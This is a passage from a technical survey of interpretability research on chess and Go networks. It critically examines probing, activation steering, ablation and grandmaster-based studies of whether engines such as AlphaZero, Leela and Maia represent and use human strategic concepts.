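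For three of the six themes, concept vectors trained only on Chess960 did worse on Chess960 than those trained only on standard chess. This is probably because the Chess960 training set had at most 40 positive examples of each theme, compared with 100 in the standard set. Lomasov and colleagues suggest instead that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network to parse.

### Are the late layers "alien"?

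The probes' accuracy peaked in early layers, then fell by 15 to 30 points by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpreted this decline as a drift towards alien representations.

A more likely explanation is that both probes in the table use only the activations at the symbol for the move, which the network receives after the 77 symbols for the position. In the first layers, those activations probably describe mainly the move itself. By the last layer, they have to represent the move's winning chances, because the network produces its output from them.

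The labels also describe moves. Only a knight can move from c3 to e4, and a move from g4 to g5 is often a pawn's. A probe at layer 2 could therefore do fairly well on "Knight Outposts" by detecting that the network chose a knight move. It would do worse in later layers as the move's value replaced its description. Any network that turns a move into a number would show such a decline, whatever concepts it used to calculate that number.

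The third probe, a small neural network that reads all the symbols, fits this explanation. On standard chess it scored 57 to 67%, around 20 points below the concept vector on every theme. If the early layers held these concepts mainly in their description of the board, a probe that reads the board should have an advantage. The low scores may also be due to having too few labels to learn from. A direct test would predict the labels from the chosen move's two squares, without using the chess network. If that gave 80%, the early-layer results would show very little about concepts. Lomasov and colleagues report neither this baseline nor one from an untrained network.

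The small number of labels is a problem for the other probes too. With 100 positive examples per theme and 1,024 activations at the move symbol, a probe can find a prominent concept but may miss a faint one. A researcher could measure this effect by training one probe for a computed concept on 100 positive examples and another on 50,000, then comparing how their accuracies change with depth.

More expert labels would also help, and collecting them would take moderate effort. The players who rated puzzles for Nie and colleagues took about an hour and a half for 30 puzzles, so 1,000 ratings would take about 50 hours. Labels from the language models that imitate those raters would be quicker to collect, but a probe trained on them would also learn the models' mistakes about chess.

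Each position in the suite is also labelled with only one theme. A position whose best move is a knight move counts as a negative example of "Open Files and Diagonals" even if an open file leads to the enemy king. If half of the negative examples had an important open file, a perfect detector of open files would be right on all the positives and half of the negatives, or 75% of a balanced test, which is below the concept vector's 78.3%. A late layer could therefore represent open files better than an early one and still get a lower score.

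Finally, the concepts may remain in a form that a linear probe can't read, as in the compressed positions of Pálsson and Björnsson. Layer 15 may also be very close to the output. Lomasov and colleagues count 18 layers, but Ruoss and colleagues report 16 for their largest network.

The decline shows that these labels become harder to predict from activations at the move symbol. The study gives no evidence of what has replaced the human concepts in the late layers, so it does not support calling those layers alien.

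### Why the Go study found verbal concepts late

Tomlin and colleagues found nearly the opposite order, with rule-defined patterns easiest to decode from early layers and words in the reviewers' comments easiest to decode from middle to late layers. They conclude that written comments describe high-level abstractions similar to those in the late layers.

Differences between the labels explain much of the conflict. Whether a reviewer writes "thickness" or "invasion" depends on how strong the groups are across a large area and on what is urgent, which a network needs many steps to work out. The chess themes depend largely on which piece moves and where it goes, as do the Go patterns found by rule, which also peak early.

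The networks' outputs differ too. A Go policy network outputs a probability for every point, so its late layers must still represent the board. Words like "pincer" and "hane" (a move that bends around an enemy stone) name moves, and a reviewer may be recommending the same move that the network favours. This could make such words easy to predict from late layers even if the network represents nothing more abstract than its choice of move. The chess network outputs the value of one move, and the probes read the part of the network where that value is computed.

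Layer numbers are also not comparable between the two studies. The Go networks are convolutional, so each layer combines a point with others nearby, and information from opposite corners meets only after many layers. The chess network is a transformer. From its first layer, the activations for one symbol can draw on any earlier symbol in the string, so its second layer may already relate a bishop on a1 to a king on h8.

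The results are also closer than the two summaries suggest. In ELF OpenGo, the scores for words tend to decline again in the final layers. Lomasov and colleagues tested only layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, which is too few to locate a peak precisely. Training whole-board probes on the same network with both kinds of label would show whether any conflict remains. Until then, neither study supports a general rule about where a network represents human concepts.

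### Experts who explained one bishop at a time

Mentions and theme names record a player's judgment without the reasons. Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008) also collected the reasons in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, where they tried to build a definition of a "bad" bishop from judgments of single positions. A bishop is bad when its own pawns stand on squares of its colour and restrict it. Players broadly agree on the idea, but even experts struggle to define it.

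Two members of the team, a woman grandmaster and a FIDE Master, judged whether Black's bishop was bad in 200 middlegame positions, and said it was in 78. A program learned if-then rules from 100 of these positions, using positional features from the engine Crafty. On the other 100, the rules were right 72% of the time, compared with about 61% for always answering "not bad".

The team then repeated the following steps:

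1. Find the training position on which the rules do worst, and ask the experts to explain their judgment of it. In the first such position, they said that the bishop was not bad because the pawns of both sides didn't seriously restrict it.
2. Turn the reason into a feature. Crafty's measure of mobility counted every piece in the bishop's way, so the team wrote a new one that counts only pawns.
3. Look for a counterexample, a position where the reason points to the wrong answer. The program found a mobile bishop that the experts had called bad.
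4. Ask the experts what distinguishes the two positions. They answered that the second bishop had more pawns on squares of its own colour, some of them in the centre.

The reason thus became "high mobility and few bad pawns". The resulting rule covered 39 of the 100 training positions, and the experts had called none of those bishops bad. After eight rounds, with seven explanations and five new features, the rules classified 95% of the test positions correctly. The new features also improved other learning methods, but the method that used the experts' reasons did best.

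"The pawns don't restrict it" is a typical partial evaluation: it is relevant to one position but wrong as a general rule. The counterexample revealed the missing condition. In ordinary annotation, nobody shows the annotator a second position and asks why the same remark doesn't apply there.

The method failed on one remark. The experts said that a certain bishop was not bad, because together with the queen it could create serious threats against the king. Možina and colleagues considered this entirely relevant but practically impossible to express in features, so they moved on to another counterexample. The remark was about attacking chances, which are also among the hardest things to capture in a hand-written evaluation.

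Rules of this kind would provide useful labels for a probe. They can classify 100,000 positions with as little computation as Stockfish 8's code, and their rate of agreement with the players whose term they define has been measured. That rate applies only to the two experts, who supplied both the judgments and the reasons, so a researcher should test the rules on other strong players' judgments before using them on a network.

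Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, define their concepts by hand and use expert commentary only as a check. They describe each position by seven numbers, such as mobility and pressure, and mark out a region of these values for each of three strategies. Their program recognises a strategy when the game stays in its region for several moves and heads towards its centre. It detected a king attack after move 15 of Tal's 1962 game against Hecht and a positional sacrifice after move 13 of Petrosian's 1961 game against Pachman, both in line with expert commentary.

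Two games are too few to show how often the program would report an attack that no annotator sees, and Banaee and Lowry acknowledge that they need a larger test. They also did not probe a network. Still, following a concept over several moves suits commentary better than labelling each position separately, because an annotator may mention an attack once and then take it for granted.

### Learning a whole evaluation from comments

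A more ambitious use of partial judgments is to train an evaluation on them. For *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy (2019) started with about 300,000 commented moves from an online forum, added material from other sites, and kept the comments that judge a move's quality. They labelled 2,090 comments by hand as positive or negative and trained a language model to classify the rest, with 91% accuracy on a test set. Classifying these comments takes more than an ordinary sentiment model, which would treat "an attack on the queen" as negative.

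The result was about 15,000 moves labelled good or bad. A second network learned to predict these labels from the board before and after each move, and an engine used the predicted probability of "good" as its evaluation.

The engine played 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. It had trouble delivering checkmate, so Kamlish and colleagues used Stockfish's evaluation after 40 moves to decide the winner, and by this standard it won 81 games. It also beat a version of DeepChess, an earlier neural engine, in two games with both programs looking only one move ahead. A beginner who avoids losing pieces should beat random moves nearly every time, so the engine learned something about chess from the comments, but not much. The comments came from players of widely varying strength, and a label of "good" doesn't distinguish a useful developing move from one that wins the game.

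Better annotators and more data did not solve the problem. In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012) used 86,767 annotated games from a commercial database, many with notes by grandmasters. Whenever two moves in the same position had different marks, such as "!" and "?", they recorded a preference for the move with the better mark, which gave 190,143 usable preferences. Fewer than 0.2% of preferences directly contradicted each other, but this is weak evidence of agreement between experts if most pairs come from a single annotator.

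Wirth and Fürnkranz used the preferences to learn new weights for the 16 features in the evaluation of Cuckoo, a strong open-source engine. The learned weights matched the annotators' preferences 65.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for Cuckoo's original weights, but the original weights were more than 300 Elo points stronger in actual games. As in the king-and-bishop example, two different evaluations fitted the same judgments about equally well, but here the judgments were real.

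Wirth and Fürnkranz (2015), in *On Learning From Game Annotations*, attribute the weakness to which positions annotators choose. Annotators mark positions they find interesting, so basic facts such as the value of extra material are hard to learn from their notes alone. AlphaZero's self-play games did not have this gap because they included early games in which the program gave pieces away and lost.

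## Experiments that test whether a network uses the concepts it encodes

A probe can recover a concept perfectly from a network whose evaluation does not depend on it. Suppose one activation records E, how exposed White's king is, and another records P, the pressure from Black's pieces around it, each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network's value for White is v = tanh(−0.5P). A probe for exposure will score an r² of 1, because one activation records exposure directly. E will also correlate with v, since exposed kings tend to come under pressure. But changing E while holding P fixed does not change v.

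This network encodes exposure without using it. An annotator who calls White's exposed king a weakness would agree with the network's evaluation in most positions, but would disagree when the king is exposed and Black has nothing nearby to attack it with. Researchers have four main ways to test whether a real network does this.

### Four ways to test for use

| Test | Example for king safety | What can mislead |
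|---|---|---|
| Change the input | Take away a pawn in front of the king and run the network again | Material and open files change too |
| Change activations | Push one layer's activations towards "unsafe king" and let the later layers run | The new activations may match no possible position |
| Remove a component | Set the output of one attention head (a part of a transformer that passes information between squares) to zero | Another head may do the same job |
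| Build forced positions | Construct positions where every move loses except one that protects the king | A search can find the move by calculation alone |

Researchers can apply any of these tests to the value head, to the policy head or to the move the engine finally plays. A result for one output doesn't carry over to the others. For example, a push that makes knight moves more likely need not change the network's value for the position.

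### Hex boards with one winning reply

Lovering and colleagues paired their probes with forced positions on a 9-by-9 Hex board. One concept they tested is the bridge, two black stones that can be connected through either of two empty cells between them. If White fills one cell, Black fills the other. To test whether the program uses this concept, they placed a bridge on the board, connected it to Black's edges and extended White's stones up to the gap, so that Black loses unless it replies in the other cell. They built 100 boards for each of seven patterns of this kind.

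Two other concepts describe cells that players should avoid filling. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already. The program passed these tests if it never filled such a cell while playing out the game against itself.

The probes and the forced positions gave consistent results about which concepts the program had learned well. By the end of training, it used all seven connecting patterns to win. Probes detected dead and captured cells less well, and in 25% of the tests the program still made moves that could not affect the result.

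Those wasted moves are not errors of evaluation, because the program learns only from wins and losses, and a slow win is worth as much as a quick one. In one winning position, most of the program's moves had values above 0.98, and it took longer than necessary to win in 49 of 100 continuations. A commentator who calls such a move "slack" is right that it is inefficient, but the remark is not evidence that the value is wrong. Lovering and colleagues used forced positions because the program passed the tests less often when it could also win by a longer route.

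For most concepts, play on the constructed boards began to improve during training before probe accuracy did. The exceptions were two ladder patterns, which probes detected easily, perhaps because they occur only along the edges and have few possible forms. The search also passed the tests on the constructed boards earlier in training than the network's policy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them by imitating the search.

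However, a search can pass the test without any concept of a bridge, because it only has to look two moves ahead to find that White wins by filling the second cell. The search's early success is therefore weak evidence that the program had the concept before the probes could find it.

As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, the forced boards also share a shortcut, since a program could pass by blocking any chain that is about to win. They did not check whether the program and the probe failed on the same boards. Because every tested pattern already reached the edges, the results don't cover bridges that will matter only later, which are what a strategic comment would usually be about. The study's evidence concerns the policy and the search, apart from a few endgame examples that concern the value.

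### Pushing AlphaZero towards a theme

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, changed activations directly. Their main aim was to find new concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn, but they first checked their method on known themes from the Strategic Test Suite. For each theme they found a concept vector u, the kind of sparse direction that Lomasov and colleagues also used. They then replaced the activations z at one layer with

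z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖u‖)u,

where ‖z‖ and ‖u‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, α (between 0 and 1) sets the strength of the change, and β sets the size of the added part. The best β overall was 0.01. With α = 0.1, for instance, the formula keeps 90% of the original activations and adds a vector 0.1% as long as they were. The added part is small but falls on few activations, so it can still matter to those.

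Schut and colleagues measured the share of puzzles in which AlphaZero's most probable move was an accepted solution. Amplifying a theme's vector increased this share, most of all for the vectors that had best identified their concept on held-out positions.

Most of the change to z is shrinkage, which could alter the move on its own. A useful control would shrink z by the same amount but add a random vector instead of u. Comparing good and poor concept vectors is a partial substitute for this control, because z shrinks by the same amount for both, but the two groups also involve different puzzles.

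The suite's labels raise a more serious doubt because they describe the solution move, so a vector for "Knight Outposts" may partly encode "move a knight". Amplifying it would then help AlphaZero solve more knight puzzles without improving its judgment of outposts. Researchers could test this by amplifying the vector in positions where a knight move is a mistake. If the vector encodes outposts, AlphaZero should not start playing knight moves there.

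The experiment measured only the chosen move, so it tested the policy and not the value. Two of the layers that Schut and colleagues changed feed both heads, so changing them also altered v, which they could have recorded with almost no extra work. They had already found concept vectors for these themes in the value head, where the vectors satisfied 92% of the comparisons between held-out positions with and without the theme. This is good evidence that the value head encodes the themes, but it doesn't show whether they affect the head's output.

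### Right moves that Leela's last layers discard

A computation can influence a network's output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero. They took the activations after each layer, switched off what the later layers would have added, and passed the result to the policy head to get the move the network would have chosen at that depth. In many tactical puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them.

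In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that on puzzles the network solves, it encodes later moves of the winning line and uses them to choose the first. Sandmann and colleagues repeated their tests on forgotten puzzles to see whether a failure to look ahead could explain them. In one test, they set to zero the single number through which an attention head passes information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. They used puzzles where an earlier test had shown look-ahead and the right move was still top at the next-to-last layer. Zeroing that number removed the move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers did so in only 9.8%.

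The network's ability to find the right move therefore depended partly on look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues also cut the corresponding link in a second head, the figure rose from 29.9% to 44.4%. Each head partly compensates for the loss of the other, so removing only one understates how much the network relies on look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding these solutions. To measure such preferences, they calculated how much each legal move would change one of Stockfish 8's hand-written scores and averaged the changes, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the network gives 60% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 40% to one that worsens it by 10, the average is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 centipawns. Late layers shifted towards safer moves on this measure.

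They then found the direction in the activations that changes such an average fastest, and used it to push the network towards putting less weight on the opponent's threats. At layer 13, this raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger increase than random directions produced. The change also recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

The 71.7% overstates the benefit of the push, because the network had failed every puzzle in that set and could only improve. On the general set, which is a fairer test, the network solved 519 more puzzles with the push and lost 129 it had solved without it. The experiment supports the idea that safe play is part of the problem but doesn't isolate it as the cause, because 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and a push towards aggressive moves should solve more of them whatever caused the original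 error. The push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to override.

Sandmann and colleagues steered only the policy, but they also read the value head. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave the player a higher winning chance after the right move than after the move the network chose. Its average estimate of that chance rose from only 21.6% in the puzzle position to 75.6% after the right move. An annotator who writes "the rook sacrifice wins" would therefore seem to contradict the value head in the puzzle position but agree with it one move later. Before counting such a comment as a disagreement, researchers should also evaluate the position after the recommended move.

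*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in another Leela network. In one position, White can give checkmate with the queen on h7, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. Lin and colleagues broke the network's computation into thousands of features, each active only in certain circumstances, and removed features to see how the move probabilities changed. They traced the low probability of the checkmate to an exaggerated weight on defence around White's pawn on g2. This fits a bias towards safety, but the analysis covers a single position, and it too concerns only the policy.

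### The same concepts at every playing strength

The network Maia-2 gives the clearest separation between encoding a concept and using it. It predicts the move that a human of a given rating would play. The rating is an input, so researchers can change the strength of play without changing the network's weights. For *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at the highest.

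Probes trained on Maia-2's activations for 172 concepts that a program can compute, such as threats to individual pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy. A concept's accuracy typically varied by about half a percentage point across the player ratings Maia-2 was set to imitate, and probes trained at one rating setting also worked at the others. When Maia-2 plays like a beginner, its activations still encode that a piece is under threat, but its move does not address the threat.

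Jiao and colleagues tried to recover the stronger moves in two ways. First, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features that are each rarely active, and amplified the features associated with the concept. Second, they retrained the output layer, which converts activations into moves, while keeping everything before it fixed.

| | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
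|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, rating below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move found, rating 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| Best move found, rating 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Moves that ignore the concept, at settings where Maia-2 had erred | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

The 82.8% shows that the beginner setting's activations contain enough information to find the best move. An output layer trained only on the highest setting's activations did nearly as well, with 80.0%. But retraining an output layer is much like training a probe whose label is the best move. It shows what a new output layer could do with the activations, but little about what the original one did with them.

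Amplifying concept features is better evidence of use, because the original output layer then chooses the move. The gain over amplifying random features indicates that the concepts can influence Maia-2's choice but have too little influence at low skill settings. Training would have encouraged this weak influence, since Maia-2 learns to reproduce weak players' mistakes. Jiao and colleagues measured only moves, and their concepts describe the current board, so the study doesn't cover plans or long-term judgments such as "initiative".

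In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) instead removed the 128 attention heads of the related network Maia-3 one at a time, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and recorded the change in the score of one move, such as a knight fork of king and queen. The average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of their effects, shows how deep in the network the important ones are. If removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 and removing one in layer 6 changes it by 0.2, the average is (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2)/0.8 = 3. If the second effect grows to 0.6, the average becomes 4.

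For knight forks, this average rose by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest settings. The contribution of one head in an early layer stayed about the same throughout, while the contributions of two heads in later layers grew four- to eightfold, reaching 30% of the total effect. A removal test at a single setting could therefore have missed the heads that matter most for strong play. The average also rose for quiet moves and blunders, but by less, so part of the shift is unrelated to forks. Litman measured only move scores, so these findings concern Maia-3's policy and not its prediction of the game's result.

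### Editing the value as a remark would predict

None of these studies changes a concept's activations and then measures the value head's response. For the remark "White's king is unsafe", such an experiment could go like this:

1. Ask several strong players, separately, whether White's king is safe in each of a few hundred positions, and where an unsafe king would matter. Suppose they agree that it costs White much more with queens on the board.
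2. On half of the positions, find the direction in the activations that separates unsafe kings from safe ones, at a layer that feeds the value head.
3. On the other half, push the activations along that direction by the usual distance between safe and unsafe positions, and record v before and after.
4. Repeat the push with random directions of the same length, and with the direction for an unrelated concept.

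If the network uses the concept the players mean, v should fall for White more than it does with the control directions, and mainly in positions with queens.

That last condition matters because unsafe kings are more common in bad positions, so the direction may partly encode "White is losing". Lin and colleagues found general signals of this kind in Leela, where one feature tends to be active when the predicted value is above 0.8 and another when it is below −0.8. A push along a general signal would lower v with or without queens, while a push along king safety should lower it only when queens are on the board.

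Researchers should compare the changes before the tanh is applied. On AlphaZero's scale, lowering the quantity inside the tanh by 0.2 changes v by about 0.20 when v is 0, but by only 0.03 when v is −0.9. If the queenless positions in the sample are more often clearly won or lost, v will move less in them for that reason alone.

The main difficulty is that concepts cannot be varied one at a time. Suppose exposure E and pressure P in the example have a correlation of 0.8. Positions with E = 1 then have an average P of 0.8, and positions with E = −1 an average of −0.8. A common way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. Here, the resulting direction raises E by 2 and P by 1.6. Pushing a balanced position along it changes v from 0 to tanh(−0.8) = −0.66, so the network would appear to use exposure even though it doesn't. The weights of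 a linear probe would point along E alone and give the right answer, but only because this network keeps exposure in a separate activation and the labels match it exactly.

Choosing safe and unsafe kings that face equal pressure would solve the problem in this example. But in real chess, pressure is part of what players mean by an unsafe king, along with open files and missing pawns. If the direction includes the influence of all these features, researchers can't tell which one changed the value, but removing that influence may leave little of the concept.

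Editing the board has the same problem. To turn a fork of king and queen into an attack on the queen alone, Litman had to move the king rather than remove it, choosing the nearest safe square where the position stayed legal and the queen stayed under attack. This removes the check but also changes the king's shelter and which squares it defends.

Researchers could instead find several directions for king safety, each from pairs of positions in which king safety changes along with a different feature, such as a missing pawn in one set and an extra attacker in another. If every direction lowers v in the positions that the players named, the most likely cause is what the directions share. If only the extra-attacker direction lowers v, the network's value probably depends on the attackers, and the players' remark matches it only because exposed kings usually face more attackers.

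## What grandmasters concluded about AlphaZero

Strong players can also judge a program directly, by watching its games or studying its analysis. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, did this as a co-author with McGrath and colleagues. They saved AlphaZero's network after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, had each version play the next, and gave Kramnik a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He gave his verdicts before seeing the probe scores or concept weights, so he could not have fitted them to those results.

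| Versions (training steps) | Result for the later version | Kramnik's main verdict | Concept weights in predicting v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions and loses it in exchanges | Material gains most of its weight between 10,000 and 30,000 steps |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The earlier version underrates its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overrates its own attacks | King safety, threats and mobility grow substantially from 32,000 steps |
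| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version knows much better which attacks will succeed | No weight measures this |

The results come from the journal version by McGrath and colleagues, where the last row adds up to only 80 games.

### How much the match is worth

The first two verdicts match the weights, but the match on material is weak evidence, because nearly any chess coach would expect a beginner to learn material first. If 90% of coaches would have guessed this without seeing the games, then studying the games would make a correct verdict at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely as general experience would.

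Kramnik's judgment about king safety is more specific, because he singled it out even though threats and mobility also gained weight in the same period. However, he also thought the later version was somewhat stronger in every respect.

The games and the weights also measure different things. A game shows which weakness decides the result. The 16,000-step version lost so much material that a poor sense of king safety would hardly have affected the result, so Kramnik could have seen an understanding of material appear first even if the network had learned both concepts together. The weights describe how v varies across positions from human games, whereas the moves Kramnik saw also depended on the policy head.

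Kramnik's third verdict has no counterpart among the weights, because Stockfish's king-safety score doesn't measure whether an attack will work. A researcher could still test the verdict against the value function by collecting the positions in which the 64,000-step version had just sacrificed material for an attack, and comparing its v with a deep search by a stronger engine. If Kramnik is right, v should be too high in those positions, and by more than in others. The 128,000-step version should make a smaller error in the same positions.

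### Did tactics come before position?

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play. Tactics are short, forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, while positional play is the pursuit of slower gains, such as better squares for the pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that search explains the order. Early in training, the policy head gives all legal moves almost equal probability, which keeps the search shallow. With 800 simulations, a search that tries 20 moves at every turn reaches a depth of about two half-moves, while one that tries three reaches about six.

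To test the remark, Kramnik chose ten tactical openings, such as the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian, and ten quiet ones, such as the Berlin defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined. Opening theorists regard all twenty as equal for both sides. The versions played 100 games from each opening at about a second per move, so each row of the next table covers 1,000 games.

| Versions | Openings | Later version won | Drew | Lost | Elo gain |
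|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Quiet | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Quiet | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

McGrath and colleagues call the larger tactical gains circumstantial evidence, but the evidence may be weaker than that. Counting a draw as half a point, the later version scored 89.1% in the tactical openings and 87.7% in the quiet ones in the first pairing. That 1.4-point difference has a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily be chance. The 3.6-point difference in the second pairing is 2.6 standard errors if the games are independent, but they may not be, because each set of 1,000 comes from just ten openings.

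Draws are a bigger problem, because quiet openings produce more of them, and this holds down the stronger side's score whatever its skills. Excluding draws, the 64,000-step version won 64 games for each loss in quiet openings and 20 in tactical ones. For the 128,000-step version, the ratios were about 10 and 4. By this measure, the later version's advantage was greater in quiet positions.

The Elo figures also don't match what "before" implies. If tactical skill had come first and positional skill had caught up, the quiet openings should show the larger gain at some later stage. The tactical gain was larger in both pairings, so tactical skill growing faster throughout would explain the figures at least as well. The journal version's main text omits this experiment.

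### Finding concepts that have no name

Kramnik described AlphaZero's progress in terms that players already used. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead started from the network and looked for new concepts that they could teach to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; preprint 2023).

They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each, they compared the line of moves that AlphaZero's search chose with an inferior line that it rejected. Let z⁺ be the network's activations at some depth of the chosen line and z⁻ those at the same depth of the rejected one. The method looks for a sparse concept vector u such that

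u·z⁺ ≥ u·z⁻ at every depth.

A vector that meets this condition represents something the chosen line has more of, such as active pieces. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. Rejected lines that branch off later add more conditions on the same vector. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines with nearly equal values and visit counts, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

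Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that a vector represents a specific idea. The search chooses lines that lead to higher values, so a vector that represents only how well the game is going might meet many of the conditions.

The candidates then had to pass two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected positions in which the vector separates the chosen line from the rejected one, and called them prototypes. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the finished version in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

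The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of each set. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

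"Novel" here means the concept fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from grandmasters' games. If players understood an idea but rarely reached positions that call for it, perhaps because opponents avoid those positions, the filter would still count the idea as unknown to humans.

### Four grandmasters and eleven more puzzles

The acknowledgements in the preprint by Schut and colleagues name the four grandmasters as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The individual results are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three phases:

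1. Solve four puzzles for each concept, and write down the reasoning. The puzzles are prototypes, and the solution is the move AlphaZero chose.
2. Study the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's main lines.
3. Solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, or described any of the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Reported gain in percentage points | Gain in puzzles |
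|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 | 1 |

For each of the first three players, one puzzle changes the score by 8 percentage points. The fourth player's 6-point gain is based on the preprint's phase 3 score of 7 out of 16. The journal version gives 7 out of 15, which would make the gain 9 points. Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. If the puzzles were independent trials, the 95% interval for the increase would be about 4 to 40 percentage points.

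Schut and colleagues also report that the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If the standard error measures variation between concepts, 0.12 is too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles give at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, rather than about seven. It is still probably more than luck, but its cause is less clear.

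Neither version of the study describes a control group for the grandmasters, although Schut and colleagues included a suitable control for the student network by also training it on random positions. For a comparable control, they could have shown some players AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions in phase 2 and then given them the same final puzzles. Without one, the players could have improved by learning what kind of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move is wrong, a player may start looking for a quiet, strange one.

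Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are less open to such priming because they routinely look for hidden ideas. That is plausible, but a player who solved none of the first twelve puzzles evidently had something to learn about what AlphaZero's answers look like. The new puzzles may also have been easier. They assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents systematic bias, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, difficulty could still differ by chance.

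### What counted as solving a puzzle

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable for testing whether people can learn from AlphaZero, but a matching move isn't necessarily better than the alternatives. In several of the published puzzles, AlphaZero's line ends in a position only slightly better for White, so another move might be nearly as strong. Scoring the players' choices with an independent engine would have shown whether they were finding better moves or only moves more like AlphaZero's.

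The scoring could also miss learning. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues report that in phase 3 the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and so got no credit. They call this overthinking and suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies. The players could equally have noticed the idea and disagreed with it. Counting how often they named AlphaZero's move in each phase would help to distinguish these explanations. If they named it much more often in phase 3 but chose it only slightly more often, they had learned to see the idea but not to trust it.

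### A concept that one grandmaster seemed to learn

On one concept, a grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four puzzles to two. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, the natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, and retreats it to e3 once Black attacks it with a pawn on h6. The detour helps White in a line where White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better in that line because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable; without the pawn there, White would be lost. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster wrote that the move "is clever as it provokes h6".

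In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, partly to prepare a pawn advance in front of White's king. The grandmaster had wanted to attack on the other side of the board. He or she called the queen move useful and the pawn advance "not natural".

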